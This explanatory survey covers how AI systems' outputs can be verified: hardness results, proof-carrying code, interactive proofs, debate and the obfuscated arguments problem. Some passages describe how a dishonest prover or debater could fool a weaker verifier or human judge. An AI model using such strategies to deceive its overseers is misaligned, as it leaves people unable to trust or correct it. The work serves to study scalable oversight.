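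The results are more extreme for transformers, the architecture behind most large language models. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies a simplified transformer in which each position draws information only from the position with the highest score. If accepting an input stands for misbehaving on it, then such a system can misbehave only if there is some input it accepts. The paper proves that deciding whether there is one is EXPSPACE-complete, which means that it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with exponential memory. No polynomial-time algorithm can solve it, whether or not P equals NP. The same holds for deciding whether two of these transformers accept the same inputs.

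The proof relies on very long inputs. Small transformers can count up to doubly exponential numbers, so the shortest input that one of them accepts may be doubly exponentially long. Such an input would not fit in the context window of a deployed language model. If we consider only inputs that fit, any input that causes misbehaviour is a short witness, and checking that none exists is back in coNP. That is still hard in the worst case, but much less so than EXPSPACE.

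Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, claims that verifying that an AI system's behaviour is safe is coNP-complete. Yao assumes that the architecture can implement any yes-or-no function on a large finite set of inputs, and counts a system as safe only if no input leads to catastrophic harm. The result is unsurprising under these assumptions, because somebody could build a logical formula into such a system so that it causes harm exactly when the input makes the formula true. Proving the system safe would then mean proving that no input makes the formula true. But an assumption about what an architecture could compute doesn't show that any particular trained system is one of the hard cases. Yao's conclusion that no system can be both an AI and "safety-critical" in the engineering sense goes far beyond what a worst-case theorem can support.

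Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that no checker can be sound, complete and fast at once. A sound checker never approves a misaligned system, a complete one never rejects an aligned system, and a fast one runs in polynomial time. Part of the argument applies Rice's theorem to Turing-complete architectures. Agarwal concedes that deployed language models are not strictly Turing-complete, because they have fixed context windows and finite numerical precision, and relies on a result about ReLU networks for them.

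The other part of Agarwal's argument concerns testing. A system might receive a number between 0 and 1, output 1 if the number is above a threshold θ, and count as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. A system with θ = 0.04 and one with θ = 0.06 behave identically except on numbers between the two thresholds, so a finite set of tests that misses this narrow range cannot distinguish them. The example shows a real limit of testing from the outside, but it doesn't show that inspecting a system's internals must fail, because someone who can read the parameters can compare θ with 0.05. Interpreting billions of parameters is much harder than interpreting one, however.

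Gumbau Mezquita makes the broadest claim of these papers. He argues that for Turing-complete systems that can rewrite themselves without limit, no algorithm can tell in general whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after its next change. This follows from Rice's theorem, applied to the property "stays safe after the change". He accepts that a single fixed system with finitely many states can be checked in principle, though this may take an impractical amount of computation. Because his result concerns an algorithm that would work for all self-modifying systems, it doesn't rule out a system that may adopt a change only after a checker has accepted a proof that the change is safe. In his view, such restrictions sacrifice generality, speed or exactness.

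The papers by Yao, Agarwal and Gumbau Mezquita are preprints, which researchers can post without peer review, and the paper on transformers also first appeared as a preprint. Yao writes that a machine-checked version of the core theorems is still in progress. Agarwal builds on standard results, so the scope of the mathematics is more in doubt than its correctness.

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites most of these results to argue that alignment cannot be guaranteed across open-ended conditions, but he describes them as worst-case results that do not make every restricted system hard to verify. Experience with older verification problems supports this caveat. Kupferman and Vardi point to MONA, a tool that successfully checks many specifications in a logic whose worst-case complexity exceeds any fixed stack of exponentials. *Towards Realizability Checking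 of Contracts using Theories* reports that an automatic solver handled most of the paper's test models even though the general problem is undecidable.

Worst cases matter more when the builder may be the kind of adversary Wentworth worries about. A system might also be unintentionally hard to check if it was trained without considering how it would be checked. A buyer can avoid both problems by refusing any system that comes without a proof.

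### Making the builder supply the proof

In George Necula's proof-carrying code, published in 1997, the recipient of a program sets rules that the program must obey, such as never reading memory outside its own area. The supplier attaches a formal proof that the program obeys them. The recipient's computer derives from the program a logical statement that, if true, guarantees that the rules hold, and then checks that the attached proof proves that statement.

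Suppose the program adds up a list of n entries, using a counter i that starts at 0 and goes up by one until it reaches n. The danger is that it might read past the end of the list. The supplier adds a note, called a loop invariant, that i is between 0 and n at the start of every pass. The proof then has to establish three things:

- The note is true before the first pass.
- If it is true before one pass, it is still true before the next.
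- Whenever the program reads entry i, the note and the loop's own test (i is less than n) guarantee that the entry exists.

The recipient can check these steps without running the program, and they cover lists of every length. The supplier has to find a suitable note, which can take ingenuity for a complicated loop. The recipient doesn't have to trust the supplier. If somebody tampers with the program, the recipient's computer derives the statement to be proved from the altered version. Either the old proof no longer fits that statement, or the altered program still obeys the rules.

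Proof-carrying code doesn't contradict Rice's theorem because the recipient rejects some safe programs, namely those that arrive without a proof. In Agarwal's terms, the checker is sound and can be fast, but it isn't complete. The method works well for memory rules, which are easy to state formally. Proposals for guaranteed safe AI would require proofs of far more complex properties, and those proofs would still cover only what the rules specify.

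Certifying algorithms apply the same idea to individual answers. Suppose an organiser wants to seat guests at two tables so that nobody shares a table with someone they have quarrelled with. The program outputs a seating plan or, if no plan works, a ring of an odd number of guests, each of whom has quarrelled with the next. Three guests who have all quarrelled with one another form such a ring, and two of them would have to share a table. Anyone can check either output quickly, so a careful checker will catch any wrong answer caused by a bug in the program, though the bug can still leave the organiser without a usable answer.

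The supplier of a certifying algorithm doesn't have to prove anything about the program as a whole, which could be useful for an AI system whose inner workings nobody understands. But whether the method works depends on the problem. With three tables instead of two, a seating plan is still easy to check, but nobody knows how to provide a short witness in every case where no plan is possible.

### The cost of one verified system

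The best-known large program built together with a proof is seL4, the small central part of an operating system. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein et al., 2009) reports that the program has about 8,700 lines of C code, and that the proof that this code meets its formal specification has about 200,000 lines. Designing and writing the program took about two person-years, while the proof took about twenty. About nine of those twenty went into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse, and the other eleven into the proof of seL4 itself. The team estimated that a similar proof for a new system would take about six person-years.

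By these figures, proving seL4 correct took several times as much work as building it. Most of that effort went into finding the proof. Once the proof exists, a program can recheck it without human help, so later users can confirm that the code meets the specification with little effort. The proof work also exposed 144 defects in the C code, compared with 16 found through earlier use.

The team had to design seL4 with the proof in mind. For example, the program mostly runs with interrupts switched off, which greatly reduces the number of orders in which events can occur and so the number of cases the proof must cover. The 2009 proof still assumed that the compiler, the hardware and some low-level code were correct. The formal specification was about 4,900 lines long, and people had to judge whether it described the system they wanted.

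## How can a weak checker verify a computation it could not perform?

A program that rechecks the seL4 proof has to read all 200,000 lines. In an interactive proof, the verifier asks the prover random questions instead of reading a finished proof. A prover defending a false claim will very probably give an answer that the verifier can recognise as wrong.

Suppose Ann is colour-blind, and Ben tells her that two balls that look identical to her are red and green. She holds them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks Ben whether she swapped them. If the colours differ, Ben can always answer correctly. If they are the same, he can only guess, and his chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is less than one in a million, so twenty correct answers would convince Ann that the colours differ even though she cannot see the difference.

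Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in the 1980s. As Goldreich (2017) explains in *On Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems*, such a proof must meet two requirements. Completeness means that an honest prover has a strategy that makes the verifier accept any true claim. Soundness means that no strategy can make the verifier accept a false claim, except with a small probability. Soundness must hold even if the prover has unlimited computing power and knows exactly how the verifier works, though not how its random coin tosses will land.

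### The sum-check protocol

Ann's method works for one unusual kind of claim. The sum-check protocol is far more general, and many later protocols build on it. It lets a prover convince a verifier that a very long sum has a certain value.

Suppose a machine has three switches, x, y and z, and fails whenever "(x or y) and (not y or z)" is true. A prover claims that exactly four of the eight settings make the machine fail. To turn this into a claim about a sum, we write 1 for "on" and 0 for "off", and replace the logic with arithmetic. "Not y" becomes 1 − y, "x or y" becomes x + y − xy, and "and" becomes multiplication. This gives the polynomial

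P(x, y, z) = (x + y − xy)(1 − y + yz).

P equals 1 for settings that make the machine fail and 0 for the others, so the number of failures is the sum of P over all eight settings.

The prover and verifier do all their arithmetic with the whole numbers from 0 to 100 and wrap around after 100, so 101 counts as 0, 102 as 1 and −1 as 100. Because 101 is prime, these numbers form a field, so two different polynomials in one variable, both of degree at most d, can agree at no more than d points. Here no variable appears with a power higher than 2, so the verifier rejects any polynomial of degree above 2.

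**Round 1.** The prover leaves x open, adds up P over the four settings of y and z, and sends the result, 2X + 1. The verifier substitutes 0 and 1 for X, gets 1 and 3, and confirms that they add up to 4. It then draws a random number from the field, say 5, and calculates that 2X + 1 is 11 when X is 5. The polynomial has a value at 5 even though a switch can only be set to 0 or 1. The prover must now defend the claim that P(5, y, z), summed over the four settings of y and z, is 11.

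**Round 2.** The prover leaves y open and sends 4Y² − 13Y + 10. Its values at 0 and 1 are 10 and 1, which add up to 11 as required. The verifier draws 7, where the polynomial equals 115, or 14 modulo 101. The claim is now that P(5, 7, 0) + P(5, 7, 1) = 14.

In **round 3**, the prover sends 41Z + 37. Its values at 0 and 1 are 37 and 78, which add up to 115, which is again 14 modulo 101. The verifier draws 60, where the polynomial equals 73.

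For the final check, the verifier calculates P(5, 7, 60) itself. This is −23 × 414 = −9,522, which wraps around to 73. The values match, so the verifier accepts.

Suppose a dishonest prover claims that no setting makes the machine fail. The true polynomial 2X + 1 gives a sum of 4, so sending it would expose the lie immediately. The prover must send a different polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 0. The table shows what happens if the prover lies as cleverly as it can and the verifier draws the same random numbers as before.

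| Round | Dishonest prover sends | Values at 0 and 1 add up to | Verifier draws | Value sent implies | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2X² + 8X − 3 | 0 | 5 | 88 | 11 |
| 2 | Y² + 2Y − 8 | 88 | 7 | 55 | 14 |
| 3 | Z² + 25Z + 65 | 55 | 60 | 14 | 73 |

Each polynomial passes its round's check, but each leaves the prover with another false claim to defend. In the final check, the verifier finds that P(5, 7, 60) is 73 instead of 14 and rejects.

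The prover could have escaped detection by luck. Its first polynomial agrees with the true one when X is 1 or 2. If the verifier had drawn either number, the remaining claim would have been true, and the prover could have answered honestly from then on. The second polynomial agrees with the true one at 2 and 3, and the third at 2 and 14. The prover therefore has at most a 2 in 101 chance of escaping in each round. Goldreich gives the general bound on the probability of accepting a false claim as m × d/|F|, where m is the number of variables, d is the highest degree in any one variable, and |F| is the size of the field. Here that is 3 × 2/101, or just under 6%.

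The verifier could have tried all eight settings. With 100 switches there are about 10³⁰ settings, but the protocol takes only 100 rounds, followed by one evaluation of P. If P has degree at most 10 in each variable and the field's prime has 33 digits, the verifier accepts a false claim with probability below 1 in 10²⁹. The prime must also exceed the number of settings, because otherwise a large number of failures could wrap around to 0.

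A claim that no setting makes a machine fail is a coNP claim. A checker can therefore use random questions to establish some claims of this kind that have no known short written proof.

The prover has to do much more computation. In round i, Goldreich's version of the honest prover evaluates P at (d + 1) × 2^(m−i) points. For the 100-switch machine, the first round alone takes about 7 × 10³⁰ evaluations.

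### IP = PSPACE

Lund, Fortnow and colleagues introduced the algebraic technique behind the sum-check protocol in *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems*. They used it to prove that every problem in the polynomial hierarchy has an interactive proof. The statements of these problems can alternate between "there is" and "for every", but only a fixed number of times.

Adi Shamir then extended the technique to questions with any number of alternations, like the earlier one about chess. "For every" becomes a product of the values at 0 and 1, and "there is" becomes the arithmetic version of "or". Each replacement can double the degree of the polynomial, so after many replacements the prover's messages would be too long for the verifier to read, but Shamir found a way to keep the degree low.

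It follows that every problem in PSPACE has an interactive proof with a polynomial-time verifier. The converse is easier to prove. A computer with polynomial memory can go through every possible conversation between verifier and prover, one at a time, and work out the best chance any prover has of convincing the verifier. So the class of problems with interactive proofs, IP, equals PSPACE.

For the temporal logic specifications discussed earlier, a prover could therefore convince a verifier that a controller meets its specification without the verifier doing the model checking. *iSMC* (2026) presents a model checker with this kind of interactive certification. Realizability, however, is 2EXPTIME-complete, so it provably lies outside PSPACE, and a polynomial-time verifier cannot check every answer about it by questioning a single prover.

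The theorem puts no limit on the honest prover's running time, but even a very capable AI is a physical computer and cannot carry out a protocol that requires 10³⁰ steps. Restricting the protocols to easier problems does not help enough. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2017) point out in *Delegating Computation* that the honest provers in earlier protocols take more than polynomial time even for problems that a computer can solve with very little memory. Such a prover could find the answer quickly but be unable to prove it in a reasonable time.

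### Proofs from provers without magic

Goldwasser and colleagues first published a protocol in 2008 in which the honest prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier in nearly linear time, little more than it takes to read the input. Theorists call such a proof doubly efficient. The protocol still protects the verifier against a dishonest prover with unlimited computing power.

One example is a project in which volunteers search for Mersenne primes, which are primes one less than a power of two. A dishonest volunteer could report that a range contains none. The organizers would like to check that report without searching the range again.

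The protocol represents a computation as a circuit of simple gates arranged in layers, with the input at the bottom and the output at the top. The prover first states the output. The protocol writes each layer's dependence on the layer below as a sum. A round of sum-check then reduces a claim about one layer to a claim about the value, at a random point, of a polynomial that encodes the layer below. Repeating this down the circuit leaves only a claim about the input, which the verifier has and can check for itself.

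For a circuit with S gates, d layers and an input of length n, the costs are:

- The prover's time is polynomial in S.
- The verifier's time is n multiplied by a polynomial in d and log S.
- The two exchange about d multiplied by a power of log S bits.

One run has a soundness error of at most one half, and repeating it makes the error as small as the verifier likes.

Goldreich describes a simpler protocol, from his work with Rothblum, for showing that a network contains no group of t members who are all linked to one another. Suppose an organiser has a list of which of 1,000 people know each other, and wants to know whether any four of them all do. Four names are a witness that such a group exists, but the obvious way to show that none exists is to check all of the roughly 41 billion groups of four. A prover can do that because the number of groups is polynomial in the size of the network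 when t is fixed. The verifier's work is almost linear in the size of the network, which here has about half a million pairs of people.

How much time the verifier saves depends on the structure of the computation. Its running time grows with the number of layers, so a long calculation in which each step depends on the last may take nearly as long to check as to run. A later protocol by Omer Reingold, Guy Rothblum and Ron Rothblum covers polynomial-time computations that need little memory, however many steps they take. Goldreich shows that no doubly efficient proof can exist for a problem that needs much more memory than the size of its input, and leaves open how close to that limit protocols can get.

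Programmers have since built working systems from these protocols. *Delegating Computation* credits the first implementation to Graham Cormode, Michael Mitzenmacher and Justin Thaler. *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation*, which refines the protocol, identifies the main bottleneck as the extra work a prover must do to provide a guarantee with its answer. That extra work can be large even when the prover runs in polynomial time.

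### Short arguments

A verifier can do even less work if we assume that the prover's computing power is limited. Theorists call such a protocol an argument, to distinguish it from a proof, which is sound against every prover.

Joe Kilian's 1992 method relies on the fact that any proof can be rewritten in a longer form that a verifier can check by reading only a few randomly chosen bits. *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) traces this idea to work on proofs with two provers. If the prover keeps the long proof to spare the verifier from receiving it, a dishonest prover could alter it after learning which bits the verifier will check.

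Kilian prevents this with a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. The prover takes fingerprints of the proof's pieces, then fingerprints of pairs of fingerprints, and continues until only one is left. It sends this final fingerprint to the verifier before hearing any questions. When the verifier asks for a piece, the prover sends it along with the fingerprints that connect it to the final one. For a proof with a million pieces, that takes only about twenty fingerprints.

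To alter a piece without being caught, the prover would have to find two pieces of data with the same fingerprint. A good hash function makes this infeasible, although a prover with unlimited computing power could eventually do it. In return for this weaker guarantee, Kilian's method covers every problem in NP, and the total length of its messages grows only as a power of the logarithm of the computation's length.

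Silvio Micali's version needs no conversation between prover and checker. The prover effectively obtains the random questions by applying a hash function to its own messages, so it can write down a short certificate that anyone can check later. Micali's proof of soundness treats the hash function as a perfectly random oracle, which no real function is. Goldwasser and colleagues call it "highly questionable" whether any explicit function could replace the oracle in general. Even so, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) write in *How to Avoid Debate* that systems descended from Kilian's and Micali's work are already in wide use.

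Goldreich shows that every argument that is not also a proof depends on an unproved assumption. If an unlimited prover could cheat in some protocol but efficient provers could not, there would be a gap between efficient computation and PSPACE, and nobody had proved such a gap when he wrote. An assumption about what the prover cannot compute is less comfortable when the prover is an AI more capable than the people who made the assumption. The NSA's warning about encryption, described earlier, shows that AI systems can cast doubt on cryptographic assumptions.

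### Models trained to prove their answers

A protocol for an honest prover doesn't show how to get a trained neural network to act like one. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues studied this problem in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), later published as *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs* (2025). A benchmark score of 90% does little to establish whether the answer to your own question is right. A self-proving model gives an answer and then tries to prove it to a fixed, hand-written verifier. The model will sometimes fail, but the verifier's soundness holds for every question and every model, including a dishonest one.

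In one test of the idea, a model had to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000 and prove its answer. For 212 and 159, the answer is 53. The proof is a pair of whole numbers, 1 and −1, that satisfies 1 × 212 + (−1) × 159 = 53. The verifier confirms this equation and checks that 53 divides both numbers. Any common divisor of 212 and 159 must also divide 1 × 212 + (−1) × 159, which is 53, so none can be larger than 53. A model that claimed 3 for 12 and 18 could not produce such a pair, because adding multiples of 12 and 18 always gives a multiple of 6.

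The model was a small transformer with 6.3 million parameters. In one training method, it imitated proofs that the verifier accepts. In a second, it started from a partly trained model and learned by reinforcement, updating its parameters only when the verifier accepted one of the model's attempts. A third method also used imitation but added intermediate steps from Euclid's algorithm, which can produce the proof. The team tested the models on 1,000 new pairs of numbers.

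| Training | Correct answers | Answers proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | Not applicable |
| Imitating proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Imitating proofs with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

After training by plain imitation, the model gave the right answer almost every time but could prove it only about three times in five, so a user who insisted on a proof would have rejected more than a third of its correct answers. Bellare and Goldwasser had shown in theory that a system can know an answer without being able to prove it, and this model showed a similar gap, though on a problem where the proof is easy to compute. Training with intermediate steps nearly eliminated the gap. Models trained this way also proved answers for more pairs than they could have if they had only repeated the number of steps shown in training. Reinforcement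 learning helped too, but its single run took more than a month on one graphics processor, compared with about 75 minutes for each run with intermediate steps.

This is an early demonstration on a problem that any computer can solve quickly. The verifier sends no queries and receives a single witness, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model can answer random challenges over many rounds. It also required a separate model for this one task, and a person had to design the verifier and prove it sound.

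Amit and colleagues regard reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, now widely used on large language models, as an implementation of their second method, which trains a model on a verifier's decisions. But the check in such training often just compares the model's answer with a known correct one. This helps train the model, but it doesn't give a user with a new question any proof that the model's answer is correct.

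For many tasks nobody knows how to write a verifier by hand, so other researchers have tried to train one. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) trains the verifier as well as the prover. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) studies when a learned verifier can be trusted to judge any chain of reasoning, provided the problems come from the training distribution. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) extends such guarantees to models that adapt their output to the verifier's earlier verdicts. These guarantees are weaker than classical soundness, which holds for every problem. Learning the verifier also requires reliable judgments of which reasoning is correct.

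Learning to produce checkable answers can also make a model less accurate, an effect known as the legibility tax. In the divisor experiment, accuracy fell by only about one percentage point. To avoid this loss, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) leaves the model that solves the problem unchanged and trains a second model to rewrite the solution in a checkable form with the same answer. If the first model is wrong, an honest rewrite should make the mistake easier to find. UK AISI still lists two open questions about games between a prover and a verifier: which problems allow provable guarantees, and how closely those problems resemble real uses of AI.

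### What the verifier and prover must have

The verifier needs an exact description of the computation. In the switch example, it had the formula and could calculate P(5, 7, 60) itself. In the protocol of Goldwasser and colleagues, the verifier has no time to read the whole circuit, so it needs a short rule that generates the circuit. Without that rule, it can read the circuit in advance and keep a few notes, but can safely use them for only one proof. Chen and colleagues stress that the classical protocols assume a mathematically defined computation and do not carry over to one that consults an oracle, such as human judgment.

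The prover must also be unable to predict the verifier's random choices. If the dishonest prover in the switch example had known that the first draw would be 5, it could have sent 81X + 10, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 101, which counts as 0. This polynomial equals 11 at 5, as the true one does, so the prover could have answered honestly from then on and the verifier would have accepted the false claim. If a verifier uses no randomness, its questions add nothing, because the prover could work them all out beforehand and send the whole conversation as an ordinary written proof.

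Finally, the prover must do the computation itself. The organiser with 1,000 guests avoids searching 41 billion groups only because the prover has searched them. An interactive proof could likewise spare people most of the effort of checking a safe design proposed by an AI they do not trust, but the AI would first have to find that design.

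## Can the check still work when the specification depends on human judgment?

Chen and colleagues use a long legal contract to illustrate what the classical protocols leave out. Suppose an AI system drafts a contract of 10,000 clauses, and the specification is that a careful lawyer would accept every one. The lawyer can judge any single clause, but reading them all would take her weeks, and nobody can write her judgment down as a formula. Theorists therefore model her as an oracle, which here answers "acceptable" or "not acceptable" when shown a clause. They hope to confirm that the contract meets the specification while asking her only a few questions.

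### Why the algebra breaks

In the earlier example of a machine with three switches, the verifier had a formula for when the machine fails. Suppose instead that there is no formula, and an experienced operator has to say whether each setting is dangerous. A prover claims that exactly four of the eight settings are dangerous. The sum-check protocol ends with the verifier calculating the value of a polynomial at a random point, such as x = 5, y = 7 and z = 60. The operator can judge a switch that is on or off, but not one set to 5.

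A polynomial matches all her answers, and a powerful prover could work with it. But its value at a random point is almost always a weighted sum of all eight answers, so the protocol doesn't reduce the number of questions the verifier has to ask her. The verifier would still have to ask about every setting, which is about 10³⁰ questions with 100 switches.

A proof method relativizes if it still works when every party can query the same oracle, whatever answers the oracle gives. The proof that IP = PSPACE does not relativize, because its last step depends on the computation's internal steps. No other proof of IP = PSPACE could relativize either, because if the oracle's answers are chosen at random, then with probability 1 some problems can be solved using the oracle and polynomial memory but have no interactive proof with a single prover.

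Geoffrey Irving, then chief scientist of UK AISI, and a colleague argued that an interactive proof result must relativize to be relevant to AI safety. Chen and colleagues quote this claim to motivate their own work. It is better read as a rule of thumb than a theorem, because some useful checks, such as the one for greatest common divisors, need no human judgment, and the algebra works for them. The claim is more convincing for specifications that depend on what people would approve of, since a person's judgment can't be evaluated at x = 5 as a polynomial can. Even for those specifications, a result that relativizes may fail for other reasons.

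### When a single answer decides the outcome

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved that no single-prover protocol that avoids the algebra can work for every computation. Goldwasser and Kalai (2026) explain the idea behind this result in *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation*, and the contract illustrates it well.

Suppose the lawyer would reject one of the 10,000 clauses. A dishonest prover reports the lawyer's other judgments truthfully, claims that she would accept this clause too, and concludes that the contract is fine. Every step of the reasoning is valid, so checking it won't expose the lie. The verifier has to ask the lawyer about the bad clause. If it picks 100 clauses at random, it has a 1% chance of including that one, and the prover has no reason to help it choose.

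Barbara, Chiesa and Guan's theorem rules out short arguments for arbitrary oracle computations in which the verifier asks the oracle far fewer questions than the computation does. This holds even if the verifier and prover exchange many messages, and even if we assume the prover has limited computing power, an assumption that was enough to make Kilian's method work for ordinary computations.

The theorem still allows protocols for special cases, such as computations whose output stays correct despite a few wrong answers. Goldwasser and Kalai also consider oracles that sign their answers. If the lawyer digitally signs each judgment, a dishonest prover cannot invent a judgment without forging her signature. The prover can then produce a short proof that it has a valid signature for every judgment it used, and anyone can check that proof without contacting the lawyer.

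This arrangement suits a database, which can sign millions of answers with little computation. It helps less when human attention is scarce, because the lawyer still has to read all 10,000 clauses before the prover can collect her signatures. It saves time only for the people who check the result afterwards. A signature also shows only that she gave an answer, not that her answer was right.

### Adding a second prover

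The verifier has trouble checking the contract because nobody will tell it which clause to examine. A second AI system could identify one if it were rewarded for finding a clause that the lawyer would reject. The lawyer would then read only that clause and decide whether it is acceptable.

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) turned this idea into a general method. Two AI systems each answer a question, possibly with the same answer. They take turns making short statements, and then a human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information. One system's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

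In one of the paper's examples, two debaters argue about where a traveller should go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge sees only this one line of argument, made up of points each debater thinks the other cannot answer, rather than a full list of each place's advantages.

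The mathematical version replaces vacations with formulas. Alice claims that there is a setting of switch x such that, for every setting of y, some setting of z makes the three-switch machine fail. Bob says this is false. Alice sets x, then Bob sets y, then Alice sets z. The judge checks whether the machine fails with the switches in those positions. If it does, Alice wins.

The machine fails whenever "(x or y) and (not y or z)" is true, so Alice should turn x on. If Bob then leaves y off, the machine fails whatever she does with z. If he turns y on, she can turn z on, and the machine still fails. Bob has no winning reply, so the claim is true. If Alice had left x off, Bob could have won by leaving y off too. The judge has to examine only one of the eight settings, even though the truth of the claim depends on all of them.

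With 100 switches, the debate takes 100 moves and the judge still examines one setting. Theorists can efficiently translate any problem in PSPACE into such a game. The number of moves is polynomial in the length of the problem, and a judge can check the final position in polynomial time. Debate cannot go beyond PSPACE, for the same reason that interactive proofs cannot. Debate with a polynomial-time judge therefore solves exactly the problems in PSPACE, the same class that a single prover reaches using algebra.

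This proof relativizes, unlike the algebraic one. The judge only asks about complete settings, with each switch on or off, and she can get the answer from the experienced operator as easily as from a formula. This doesn't contradict the theorem about single provers, because the liar now has an opponent, who directs the judge to the answer that matters.

Irving and colleagues match methods for training AI to numbers of turns. A system that learns to copy a judge's own answers can solve only problems in P, while one that learns to offer answers the judge can check can solve problems in NP. An opponent's reply extends this one level beyond NP, and each additional turn can add another "there is" or "for every" to the problem.

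Debate can also handle a computation with too many steps for the judge to follow. The paper uses the example of counting primes, and a small case shows how it works. There are 18 primes below 64, but suppose Alice says there are 19. She must say how many are in each half of the range. The true counts are 11 and 7, so she has to misstate at least one, perhaps by changing the 7 to 8. Bob picks that half, and Alice must split it again. After six splits she is left claiming, for example, that 63 is prime, and the judge can see that 63 is 7 × 9. For all numbers of up to 100 digits, the debate would need only about 330 splits.

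Irving and colleagues say that these theorems are analogies and do not predict what trained systems will do. They base their hopes on a further claim, that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and think experiments should test it. They also worry that judges may reject a sound argument because they dislike its conclusion.

"AI Safety via Debate" reports one small experiment, with images of handwritten digits and a trained classifier as the judge. The classifier could see only six pixels of each image and identified 59.4% of the digits correctly. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest debater won on 88.9% of the images. The liar had to commit to one wrong digit at the start, and did much better without that rule. The experiment shows that a weak judge can benefit from a contest between well-informed opponents. However, the debates lasted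 only six moves, and the debaters were search programs that could consult the classifier thousands of times before each move, which would be impossible with a human judge.

Chen and colleagues object that debate requires two equally capable AI systems, at least one of which tells the truth, and that neither condition may hold in practice. The original proposal doesn't assign either system to the false side, so both can be honest. Whether training would make them honest depends on whether honest arguments win debates.

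### How much the judge has to read

A debate can settle a hard question and still produce a transcript that nobody has time to read. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) study debate query complexity, the smallest number of bits that a judge must read across the input and transcript.

Their main technique is to make the debaters do the judge's work too. After an ordinary debate, the judge would normally run some computation on the transcript to decide who won. The technique treats this computation as a circuit of simple gates. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob either accepts her values or names one gate whose value does not follow from its two inputs. The judge then reads that gate's number, its value and the values of its inputs. In a circuit with about a million gates, the gate's number takes 20 bits, so the judge reads 23 bits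 in total. If Alice has made a mistake anywhere, Bob can win by naming the gate where she made it.

The general bound is log₂ m + 3 bits for a circuit with m gates. The paper's conclusion says that around 20 queries would be enough for an input of a million bits, regardless of how complex the problem is. That seems too optimistic, since the bound depends on the size of the judge's circuit. If the circuit has n³ gates for an input of n bits, the bound for a million bits is 63. That is still a tiny fraction of the input, and no protocol can do much better, because any function that depends on all n bits requires at least log₂ n queries.

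The paper's central theorem is that a judge who reads O(log n) bits, meaning at most a fixed multiple of log n, can decide exactly the functions in PSPACE/poly. The suffix "/poly" means that the computer may receive extra information, called advice, whose length is at most polynomial in n. The advice can depend on the input's length but must be the same for all inputs of that length.

In the proof, the advice is a look-up table that lists which bit the judge should read first, which to read next after each possible answer, and what verdict to give at the end. The theorem requires a suitable table to exist for each input length, but it doesn't require a method for finding one. A table for inputs of length n could record whether the nth program in some list halts, which no algorithm can determine for every n. PSPACE/poly therefore contains functions that no single program can compute.

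Ordinary PSPACE problems do not need this help, since a program can generate the judge's circuit from a fixed rule, and the result reduces the judge's reading to a few dozen bits or so. Where the help is allowed, however, knowing that a judge can decide a function with very little reading does not guarantee that anyone could work out what the judge should read.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how many queries a debate would need if some queries were questions about human values, and whether the judge could read so little if the debaters had limited computing power.

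### Flaws that neither debater can find

The second of these questions affects the whole approach, because the theorems assume that both debaters have unlimited computing power. In the prime-counting debate, an honest Alice must know the true count before she speaks. The best method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly as many steps as the square root of the size of the range. For numbers of up to 100 digits, that is about 10⁵⁰ steps, more than any physical computer could perform. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras object that the original framework needs an honest debater who can simulate AI systems for an exponential number of steps. They designed protocols for debaters limited to polynomial time.

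A limited debater may know that an argument is wrong but be unable to say where the error is. Elizabeth Barnes and colleagues ran into this problem in experiments at OpenAI, which she and Christiano discuss in *Debate update*. People played the debaters, arguing about the answers to physics problems before human judges who did not know the answers.

The team repeatedly looked for ways a dishonest debater could win and changed the rules to prevent them, but one strategy survived. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving recalls that the dishonest debater would give a complicated argument that sounded right but led to a false conclusion. Neither side knew which of its many parts was wrong. The honest debater could say only that the argument must have a flaw somewhere, and the dishonest one could reply that an opponent who knew of a flaw would point it out.

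This became known as the obfuscated arguments problem. According to the team's summary, reproduced in BlueDot Narrated's *Debate Update*, a dishonest debater can often construct such an argument, and the team had no fix.

The semiprimes discussed earlier are an example. Suppose N is the product of two secret 1,000-digit primes. Alice claims that N has no divisor between 2 and its square root. She supports this by dividing the range in half and claiming that neither half contains a divisor, and she is ready to divide each half again. Bob knows that she is wrong because a quick test shows that N is not prime. But the test doesn't reveal N's divisors, so he does not know which half contains the smaller prime.

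If Bob challenges the wrong half, Alice is defending a true claim and will win. To expose her, he would have to choose correctly more than 3,300 times in a row. Alice doesn't know where the divisor is either, and she doesn't need to. In this example, Bob could still refute her by showing the judge the result of the quick test, but someone who distrusts a long argument about physics usually has no such test.

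The judge cannot solve the problem with a simple rule about the burden of proof. If she accepts every argument in which nobody can find a flaw, false conclusions will win whenever the argument is complicated enough. If she rejects an argument because the other side insists it has a flaw, without identifying it, the other side can defeat any true conclusion that requires a long argument.

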